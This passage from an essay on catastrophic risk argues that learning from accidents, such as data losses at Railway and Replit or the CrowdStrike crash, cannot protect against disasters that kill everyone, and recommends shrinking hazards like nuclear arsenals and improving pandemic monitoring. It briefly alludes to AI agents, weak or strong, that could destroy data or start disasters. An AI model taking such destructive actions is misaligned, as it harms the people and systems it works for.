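Accidents, by contrast, can lead companies to add safeguards, as Railway, Replit and CrowdStrike all did after losing data or crashing customers' computers. Learning from accidents works when the first one is small enough to recover from. It is a poor way to protect a power grid, and it can't protect against a disaster that kills everyone.

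People can also reduce the hazard itself before anything sets it off. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons and watching more closely for pandemics. In Haddon's terms, the first reduces the amount of the hazard and the second helps people counter the damage early. Both would help whether a weak agent, a strong agent or a person started the disaster.
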